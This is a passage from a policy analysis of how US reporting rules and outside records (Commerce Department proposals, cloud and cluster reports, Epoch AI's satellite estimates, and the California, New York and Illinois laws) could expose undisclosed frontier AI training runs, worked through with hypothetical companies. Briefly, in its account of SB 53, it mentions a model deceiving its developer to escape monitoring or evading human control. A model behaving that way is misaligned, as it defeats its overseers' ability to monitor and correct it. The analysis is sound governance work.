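| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | Seven quarterly nil returns, if Dogwood plans no other large run |

When a company plans a run well ahead, this schedule gives the government three to six months' notice. That compares well with clinical trials, where researchers need only register before the first participant joins. However, Dogwood could have started training on 15 September without anyone's consent, even if it had answered none of the bureau's questions. The bureau's only remedy would have been the penalty for not responding.

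The government gets less notice when a company starts training soon after deciding to. If Dogwood had decided on 20 July, five days after a filing date, its first notification would have been due on 15 October, a month after training began. A run that started on 1 August and finished on 10 October could have been over before the government heard of it. Neither case would have broken a rule, because the duty to announce a plan arises only on a filing date. A dishonest company could also claim to have decided in July when it had decided in March, and only its internal messages would prove otherwise.

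The proposed rule also left developers some room to misdescribe their training. The order's threshold applied to all the compute used to train a model, but the proposed rule applied to a "training run". The rule defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but did not specify whether a company had to add the stages together. If a developer used 9×10^25 operations for pre-training and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2×10^26 would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would on its own. Post-training now takes a growing share of compute, so many developers could have been in this position.

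The bureau did close one gap of this kind. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which the rule counted as two operations. A company that counted it as one would have reported half its compute, as Cedar did, without technically fabricating anything.

The paperwork would have been light for companies of this size. The bureau expected the survey to take about 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. For fifteen companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work.

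### Companies that never filed

The nil return is the part of the proposed rule most relevant to undisclosed development. A company that had reported a run or a cluster and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this by email for each of the next seven quarters. If it stopped replying during that time, the bureau would notice. After the seventh return, the company would not have had to email again until it had something to report.

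A company that had never filed a notification did not have to file a nil return. If Alder had trained its model without notifying the bureau, the bureau would have had no records on Alder, just as it had none on companies that did not train models.

The rule's operative text limits the quarterly duty to the seven quarters after a notification. The bureau's introduction is less clear. It describes covered persons with nothing to report as having to confirm that each quarter, which sounds as if every covered person had to file. Since the definition of a covered person includes every American citizen, that reading would have required every citizen to email the Commerce Department each quarter.

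The bureau could have asked for nil returns from a narrower group, such as the recipients of its January survey. Each recipient would have had to file either a notification or a denial every quarter. This would not have reached a company like Alder, but it would have put a company like Birch in a difficult position four times a year. Under the proposal, companies that completed the survey would have to submit information quarterly, but it was unclear whether a company that had reported nothing above the threshold in January 2024 would have to keep confirming that.

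Nil returns also gave a borderline company a small reason not to file. One notification would bring questions on topics that the bureau could extend at will, followed by nearly two years of quarterly emails. A company planning a run of about 10^26 operations could avoid this by planning a slightly smaller one. It would have nothing to hide, but the government would know no more about it than about Alder.

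### Comments on the proposal

The bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive".

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies most likely to file, did not oppose the rule. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked the bureau to collect reports twice a year instead of quarterly, allow more time for answers, adjust some definitions and store the answers securely. OpenAI wanted the bureau to ask only for "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

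Anthropic's request for twice-yearly reports would have considerably weakened the advance notice. If reports still covered the next six months, a company that planned well ahead could have given anywhere from six months' notice to none, depending on when training started. A company that decided just after a filing date could have trained for nearly six months before reporting, instead of nearly three. OpenAI's request for standard questions would have made different companies' filings easier to compare, but it might also have stopped an official from following up on an odd answer.

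The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, opposed the rule, arguing that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law that the government should not use in normal times for purposes unconnected with defence industry. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Distilled models support the concern about missed models, since they can be capable without much training compute. The concern about open-source projects seems weaker, because few of them could have afforded to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations.

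Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* recommended stronger requirements, arguing that AI capabilities are improving fast and that the government needs information to prepare for threats to national security and public safety.

### Revocation and the fate of the rule

In October 2024, Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect soon unless the next administration changed course. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so the bureau kept its general power to survey industries.

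The proposed AI reporting rule was still on the bureau's list of planned regulations more than seven months after the revocation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces the spring 2025 list, published around September of that year, which places the rule under "Final Rule Stage". The listing is little evidence that anyone was working on the rule. The bureau could not have issued it as written, because it cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority and existed to carry that order out.

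The bureau seems neither to have finished the rule nor to have formally withdrawn it. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a page that collects the official documents on the rule, listed only the original proposal in early 2026. The Commerce Department published a newer agenda in August 2026 and may have moved or dropped the rule's entry there. In practice, the rule ended when the order did. No company sent a quarterly notification under it, and the federal government has used this authority to collect reports on AI training only once, in the January 2024 survey.

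The duty ended quickly partly because one president had created it by executive order, and another could revoke it the same way. Congress wrote the registration requirement for drug and device trials into law in 2007, so removing it would take another act of Congress. A lasting requirement makes unreported runs easier to detect, because officials need several years of filings before they can see that a company that usually reports two runs a year has reported none.

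### The voluntary scheme of 2026

Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not define the "covered frontier models" to which it applies. It gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process that would test models' cyber abilities to decide which ones qualify.

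The scheme covers the release of models, not their training. Suppose Dogwood began its run a year later, in September 2026, and planned to release the model on 1 June 2027. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have received notice of the run in April 2026. Under the 2026 order, officials would first see the model in early May 2027, about a year after that notice, and only if Dogwood agreed. If Dogwood kept the model for its own engineers, there would be no release date and so no occasion for the company to offer it to officials.

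The later examination would be better in some respects, because officials with access to the model can test it themselves, whereas a notification contains what the company chooses to write. Officials could discover that a developer had understated the model's ability to attack computer systems, which they could not learn from a form. The choice of trigger also deals with Omaar's objection, since a model trained with little compute would still be covered if tests showed it was dangerous.

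NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these did not cover every frontier developer. The Service expects similar gaps in the new scheme if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Developers can refuse without penalty, so no one could infer the reason from a refusal. A developer may have something to hide, or its lawyers may dislike probing questions about training data and model design.

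Developers also have to consider what the government might do with the results. The administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how such measures affect companies' willingness to comply.

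## Records kept by others: chip clusters, cloud providers and satellite images

Officials can find unreported training runs only if they have other records to compare with developers' notifications, just as medical researchers can compare trial registries with the files of ethics committees. Executive Order 14110 provided for two such records. It required owners to report the country's largest computing clusters, and it instructed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order before the government had collected much information of either kind. Since then, the best outside evidence on large-scale AI computing has come from Epoch AI, which uses satellite images and building permits to find data centres.

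### Reports on large clusters

In the order, Biden told the department to require any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Until the department set other conditions, the duty covered clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

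This duty was broader than the one on developers because it also applied to owners who trained nothing. Birch, the invented company that kept its largest model for its own engineers, would have had to report its chips even if it did not report the model. An official who saw that Birch had reported a very large cluster but only two small runs could have asked what else it was using the chips for.

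But Birch would have written both reports, and a company with its own data centre controls almost everything the government learns about the site. Birch would not have had to lie about its cluster, because the order asked how much computing power the cluster had, not how Birch used it.

If a company rented its chips, the cloud provider would have reported the cluster, so the record would have been independent of the company. It still would not have exposed Alder, the start-up that trained on rented chips, because the provider did not have to name its customers. The government would have learned only that a provider had, for example, 150,000 chips in Ohio.

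Capacity alone is a weak check on what owners report, because a large cluster can complete many large training runs in a year. At a third of its theoretical maximum, a cluster at the threshold performs about 10^27 operations a year, enough for ten runs of 10^26. If the owner reports one such run, the other nine-tenths of the work could be experiments, answers to users' questions, or nine unreported runs.

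The department probably received some cluster reports, since compute providers were among those that answered its January 2024 survey.

### What a cluster at the threshold can do

Whether a cluster reached 10^20 operations per second depended partly on the numerical precision its owner assumed, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating data-centre capacity lists an Nvidia H100 at about 1.98×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half that on 16-bit numbers. The threshold therefore corresponds to about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision or 101,000 at 16-bit. The order did not name a precision. Its reference to a "theoretical maximum" favours the faster 8-bit rate, but a company with 70,000 H100s could have used the 16-bit rate to argue that it was below the threshold.

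A cluster at the threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real runs are slower, and at a third of that speed the run would take about 35 days. The table gives the same calculation for smaller clusters, with H100s counted at 16-bit precision.

| H100 chips | Maximum operations per second | Days for 10^26 at the maximum | Days at a third of it | Cluster report due? |
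|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 | 10^20 | 12 | 35 | Yes |
| 51,000 | 5×10^19 | 23 | 69 | No |
| 35,000 | 3.5×10^19 | 33 | 99 | No |
| 20,000 | 2×10^19 | 58 | 174 | No |

So a cluster a fifth of the size could have finished a reportable run in under six months, and its owner would not have had to report the chips. That is slow, but pre-training often takes months anyway.

The lists of clusters and runs would therefore not have matched fully even if everybody had been honest. Some reported runs would have used unreported clusters, and many reported clusters, such as those that only serve users, would have had no reported run. Officials could not have treated a mismatch as a sign of concealment. To cover every cluster that could finish a reportable run within six months at a third of its maximum speed, the government would have had to lower the cluster threshold to about 2×10^19 operations per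 second and accept filings from more owners.

### What cloud providers would have reported

The plan for cloud providers came closer to an independent record. A US provider of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers on which customers run their own software, would have had to report any foreign person who used its servers to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Biden based this part of the order on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The declared emergency concerned foreign cyberattacks, so the plan covered only foreign customers.

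Until the department defined such models, the order required reports only for runs that needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer could have completed a run of that size on 50,000 H100s in ten weeks without meeting the second condition, so the provider would not have had to report it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the details in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule it proposed on 29 January 2024, three days after sending developers its survey. The proposal left the technical definition of a reportable model to later rules. A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that resulted, or could result, in the training of such a model, and the bureau's worked examples show that "knowledge" included having reason to believe this.

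In the simplest example, a foreign company signs a contract to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a qualifying model. The duty to report could also begin during training, if changes gave the provider reason to think that the model would qualify after all. If a US company trained a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, the company had to report and the building's owner did not.

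The provider had 15 calendar days to file, and signing a contract could start that period. The government might therefore have learned of a run before it began, and from the provider rather than the developer. Suppose Elm, a hypothetical foreign company, signed a contract on 1 March to use a cluster at the threshold and started training the same day. The provider's report would have been due on 16 March, when a 35-day run would have been less than half finished. If Elm had rented the chips through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had until 16 March to tell the US provider, and the provider until 31 March to tell the bureau, five days before the run ended on 5 April.

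US providers also had to bar foreign resellers from selling their services unless the resellers sent in these reports. That would have made the providers gatekeepers over a part of the market that the bureau could not easily reach.

The rule would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to certify every year that their checks were up to date. Each provider would also have had to state in the certificate how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer, which would have given the government a rough idea of how many customers the record might be missing. Providers with a good programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the reports on training, so an exempt provider might have had to report its foreign customers without having checked who was foreign.

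The reporting burden looks small. The bureau expected a report on a training run to take about 20 minutes. It judged that four large providers dominated the market, so they would have held most of the records, but it could not say how many small resellers there were.

### Checking a developer against its cloud provider

The bureau could rarely have used providers' reports to check a developer's own filing, because the two duties applied to different developers. The quarterly rule would have required "U.S. persons" to notify the bureau themselves, while the cloud rule would have required providers to report training by customers who were not US persons. The main overlap would have been American subsidiaries of foreign companies, whose runs a provider might have had to report as training "on behalf of" a foreign person. If Alder was American, its provider had no duty to report it.

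If the government had extended the duty to American customers, providers could have used their invoices to rule out reportable runs by most of them. A run of 10^26 operations takes at least 14 million H100-hours, even if every chip operates at its maximum 8-bit speed throughout, so a customer who bought fewer hours cannot have done one on those chips. A customer who bought more might have used the hours to train a reportable model or to serve users, and the provider would not always be able to tell which.

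Invoices would be less useful for detecting a misdescribed run. Suppose that Cedar, the company that reported half its true compute, rented 120 million H100-hours. At 16-bit precision, those chips could have performed at most 4.3×10^26 operations. If Cedar really used 2.8×10^26, the chips ran at about 65% of their maximum. If it used 1.4×10^26, the figure in its filing, they ran at about 33%. Both rates are plausible, so an official could not have detected the false figure from the invoice alone. The official would also have needed logs of chip utilization, which often only the customer has.

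### What became of the cloud rule

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed that the government should stop foreign attackers from using American cloud services, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some respondents to an earlier notice in 2021 similarly said that skilled attackers know how to get round identity checks. Others doubted the part of the plan that let the government ban or restrict foreign accounts, and expected customers to move to providers outside the US. That would also make the record less complete, because US providers know nothing about runs on other companies' chips.

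The bureau took comments until 29 April 2024 and seems to have gone no further. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The instruction to collect reports on training runs ended when Biden's order was revoked. The identity checks rest on an earlier order, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, so the bureau could still revive that half of the rule.

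Since then the bureau has relied on licences. In May 2025 it warned that exporters may need a licence to supply American chips or cloud services for training the models of companies based in China, according to Kharon, which sells data for checking compliance with sanctions and trade rules. The warning applies when the exporter knows, from public information or from the customer, of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A licence requirement can stop a particular run, but it does not produce a list of runs, because a provider that knows of no such link does not have to file anything.

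### Finding data centres in satellite images

Epoch AI has no legal power to demand information, so it relies on what anyone can see or look up. Its researchers learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of newly cleared land. They confirmed that the site was Amazon's by comparing its buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were looking for one of Meta's buildings in a business park and found data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

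Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data centre has large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most informative. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the units' capacity shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. Epoch counts the units and their fans, estimates how much heat each can remove, and subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment. It then divides the remaining power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server, to estimate the number of chips, and multiplies that number by the speed of one chip to estimate the site's total computing capacity. If Epoch does not know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner was buying at the time.

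At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. Such a close match is not typical. Epoch found that its estimates of the power available for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misreading the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

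Permits are a separate source of evidence. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a company usually needs a permit for them, and the application lists their number and capacity. Epoch compared six estimates of the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch has published its method but not a detailed explanation of how to read the images. Other analysts may therefore find the work hard to repeat.

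Epoch AI now covers 99 data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The table lists the five sites with the most computing power. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers. The last column assumes that every chip at the site works on one run at a third of its maximum speed.

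| Site and owner | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the order's cluster threshold | Time for a run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 29 | 29 hours |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 20 | 41 hours |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 16 | 51 hours |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 15 | 55 hours |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 15 | 55 hours |

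Epoch's record also covers places outside the reach of American law, where the Commerce Department could not have required companies to report their clusters. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a list of the group's work on the subject, includes a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is twice the order's threshold.

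### What the images leave out

Epoch estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. To get this figure, it separately estimated how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, then calculated what share of them its known sites could hold. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that total sales passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The sales figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because chip makers seldom publish exact numbers.

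Matching of this kind shows how many chips are missing but not where they are. Most are probably in ordinary places that nobody has catalogued yet, and Epoch has been adding sites quickly, from 86 in September 2026 to 99 now. Epoch warns that it may overlook obscure sites and that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power. A cluster at the order's threshold would fall in that range, needing only about 43 MW at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing speed. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to identify because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

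For the sites Epoch has found, the biggest gap in its data is how they are used. The group says that AI data centres may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models, and its estimates do not separate these uses. It often does not know who uses a site either, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for any given data centre is often secret. Its power figures are for a site's capacity, and average use is typically 60–80% of that because of idle time and maintenance.

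A company with a site like Colossus 2 could therefore complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over a day, or a third of one per cent of a year. Nobody could tell that day from the day before using satellite images, so Birch could keep a model secret even if its building were visible.

Larger runs are harder to hide. A run of 10^28 operations, a hundred times the old federal threshold, would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about four months at a third of its maximum speed. The company would have to move or delay its other work, and many people inside and outside the company would notice. A record of known capacity is therefore better evidence against a very large hidden run than against one just over the threshold. To use that record, an official would need the company to account for how it used its chips, which the order did not require.

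### Outside estimates of training compute

An official could also compare a notification with Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train finished models. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Epoch's figures of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and for DeepSeek-V3, the official could use the developers' own figures of 3.8×10^25 and 3.3×10^24 FLOP, respectively.

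On these estimates, GPT-5 used about a third less compute than the federal threshold of 10^26, so the 2024 proposal would not have required OpenAI to notify anyone of the training run. As with GPT-4.5, though, the margin is smaller than the average error of Epoch's estimates from test scores.

The usual formula for estimating training compute uses the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Outsiders can apply it best when companies publish both numbers, but those companies have usually disclosed enough that an outside estimate is hardly needed. Companies that keep their models' weights private seldom publish either number. The formula is also becoming less useful as post-training grows, because it omits the compute used for reinforcement learning.

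Epoch does not appear to have published training-compute estimates for the closed models of 2026. These are the models most likely to have crossed 10^26 FLOP, so there is no public figure to compare with a filing for the newest models from the largest companies. Data-centre estimates are not a substitute, because they give only the maximum compute a company could have used, and for sites as large as those in the table, that maximum is far above any threshold now in law.

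### Could a company hide a large run?

In August 2024, while the federal reporting duty was still in force, *Certified Safe* proposed approving frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. It classed unreported training as a "shallow", or fairly easy, challenge because "large-scale training without detection is quite difficult". It gave three main reasons. Only a few data centres could train a frontier model, and their owners already had to report them to the government. Cloud providers could check who their customers were. A regulator could also audit large data centres, at random or routinely.

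The first of these reasons relied on the order's cluster reports, which Trump ended five months later. The second relied on the cloud rule, which the bureau never finished and which would have covered only foreign customers. As for audits, the Defense Production Act gave the government power to inspect, but the proposed reporting rule did not provide for routine inspections.

The number of suitable data centres has also grown. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing speed, a site needs 43 MW to reach the cluster threshold, well below the size of most sites that Epoch tracks. The 94 sites below the top five by power average about 120 MW. Many use other chips with different ratios, so the comparison is rough, but more than a few sites could now hold a run of 10^26 operations.

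*Certified Safe* described a company secretly using a model inside its own offices as a greater concern, and rated it a "deep" challenge. It said the risk was somewhat reduced because the company would first have to train the model, which it said regulators could detect. But its argument was mainly about finding the site, and the authority would still know nothing about Birch's run even though the site would be on every list.

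Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on risks from advanced AI, agrees with part of the 2024 argument. He writes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because it uses too much power and land. But he thinks newer training methods could let a developer spread a large run over many smaller sites, each too small to trigger a duty to register. If he is right, a developer could avoid detection more easily than *Certified Safe* assumed. His finding comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments, so it shows what may be feasible, not that any company has done it.

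Rahman proposes several countermeasures, most of which rely on records that the developer does not control. Chip tracking would follow chips from the maker to the buyer, so that an authority could ask about a large purchase that matched no known data centre. Forensic accounting would look for spending that a company's declared activities cannot explain. He also recommends that any law on large models come with a requirement to register clusters above a threshold for computing speed, memory or both. The US had a version of this requirement in 2023 and has since dropped it.

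His remaining proposal is whistleblowing, which *Certified Safe* also supports. That paper gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. The company gave regulators false, technical-sounding explanations until August 2015, when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told them the truth. Regulators already had the cars and had noticed the discrepancy in emissions, but they had lacked someone who knew the reason and was willing to tell them.

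Chip tracking and cluster registration could lead an authority to Alder's provider, or to a developer that had bought chips quietly. They would do little about Birch, because they would only find chips that Birch had already declared. An employee could expose Birch's run, and so might an accountant with access to the company's books, if its payments for training data and staff could only be explained by a third model.

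## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since the federal duty ended in January 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering the same developers, each with a threshold of 10^26 operations. None of these laws requires a company to tell anyone that it is training a model. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a model. New York and Illinois will also keep public lists of the largest developers, but a company can join either list without naming any models.

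*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because the companies they cover will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. If so, the state filings are the closest thing the US now has to a registry of frontier developers.

### Who California's law covers

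California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has begun to train one and intends to use that much. It therefore applies from the first day of a run intended to pass the threshold. From that day the company may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or punish its safety staff for reporting dangers to the authorities. But the company does not have to announce that it has become a frontier developer, so the state may not know that the act applies to it.

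The act's compute total includes the original training run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The federal proposal of 2024 did not specify whether a company had to add these stages together.

It is less clear whether companies that modify other people's models count as frontier developers. Suppose a company downloads a model that somebody else trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The result is a frontier model, since the original run counts. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that "the person has used", and this company used only 10^24 operations.

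Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Money from investors is not revenue, so Alder, the invented start-up that trained on rented chips, could raise $2 billion and spend it all on computing without becoming a large frontier developer, as long as no business with large sales controlled it.

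The act's civil penalty applies only to large developers. If Alder released its model without publishing anything, it would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek the penalty.

### What developers publish, and when

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses internally and the security of unreleased weights. But it describes methods, so it need not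 mention any particular model.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these documents. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

All frontier developers, large or small, must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model. The report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can include all this in a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model.

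California's act does not require the transparency report to state how much compute the company used, when training began, where the chips were, or which other models it used as teachers, so an official could not check a cloud provider's invoice against the report. The company publishes the report on its website instead of filing it with the state, so the act does not give California an official list of models.

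The report is due before or at deployment, which the act defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving a model to the company's own engineers or lending it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing doesn't count.

Dogwood, the invented company from earlier, starts a large run on 15 September 2026 and plans to release the model on 1 June 2027. The federal proposal of 2024 would have required notice in April 2026. Under SB 53, Dogwood's first public document about the model is due on 1 June 2027, eight and a half months after training began. The medical equivalent would be registering a trial on the day the drug goes on sale. If Dogwood cancels the release, it never has to publish the SB 53 document.

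Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore recover the removed passages, but only from documents the company had published.

### Confidential reports on models in internal use

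Every three months, large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are the filings most likely to reveal an unreleased model, but the public can't read them. The Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

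Birch, the company that kept its largest model for its own engineers, would come under this duty if its revenue was high enough. If its published framework promised a risk assessment before its engineers used any new model widely, skipping the assessment would be a violation, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. These rules should therefore lead Birch to assess the hidden model and send a summary to an official.

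Birch could still avoid revealing the model. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that made none that quarter has nothing to send, and the act does not require it to report that it made none. The act also does not expressly require the summary to name the model or give its compute. Birch may replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one if it tells the Office in writing. Birch would break the law if it left the model out of its summary, but the Office has no other list of Birch's models that would show the omission.

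The state could also learn of an unreleased model through an accident. Any frontier developer, including a small one like Alder, must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it and state whether the incident involved internal use. If lives are in immediate danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

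The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The last category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. If an unreleased model broke into an outside company's database and did modest damage without deceiving its developer, the developer would probably not have to report it.

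A large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, or to report an incident, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty is about 1.4% of what Heim and Koessler estimate the chips for a run at the threshold cost.

### Registering the company

New York came closer to a registry. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. It replaced the whole original text, and most of the new version follows SB 53, including the transparency report at deployment.

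The main addition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer whose model is already running in New York will have to file before then.

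The statement must include the developer's name and any other names it trades under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three people to contact. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A company with a publicly traded parent has to list only owners of at least half. The statement does not have to include models, training runs or amounts of compute.

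Illinois copied this arrangement almost word for word in SB 315, which had become law by July 2026. Developers there must have a statement on file from 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them to file it with the state's emergency management agency.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must register | No | From January 2027, renewed every two years | From January 2027, renewed every year |
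| Public list of developers | None | Yes, names of those that filed | Yes, names of those that filed |
| Public report on a model | At release | At release | At release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Quarterly, or on a schedule the developer sets | Quarterly, or on a schedule agreed with the state | Quarterly, or on a schedule agreed with the state |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
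| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Filing that must name a run or its compute | None | None | None |

Reviewers could find unregistered clinical trials because they looked up each trial separately. If the registries had listed only the hospitals that carry out research, the reviewers would probably have found every hospital and concluded that nothing was missing. New York's list will work in the same way, with one entry per developer however many models it has.

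Both laws require developers to renew the statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". This wording seems to imply that the statement names a model, and the requirement makes little sense because it doesn't.

The forms could still change, because both laws let the state require information in the statement beyond the items they list. New York's office may also write rules, and may consider further reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use these powers to ask each company for a list of its models, including unreleased ones, without new legislation. A company might object that a form designed to identify developers shouldn't require details of their research. The examples in the rulemaking clause, such as information about past incidents and copies of frameworks, don't make clear whether the office could require such a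 list.

The ban on developing a model without a statement resembles a licensing rule, but a company can go ahead without either state approving the statement. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus the company's unpaid share of the cost of running the scheme. A company that didn't file for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large".

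Because the states divide the costs among companies, each company has a small reason to notice when another that should be paying is not. If New York's office cost $3 million a year and five companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $600,000. A sixth company would reduce that to $500,000. Companies are often in a good position to know which rivals are training large models, because they compete for the same engineers and chips.

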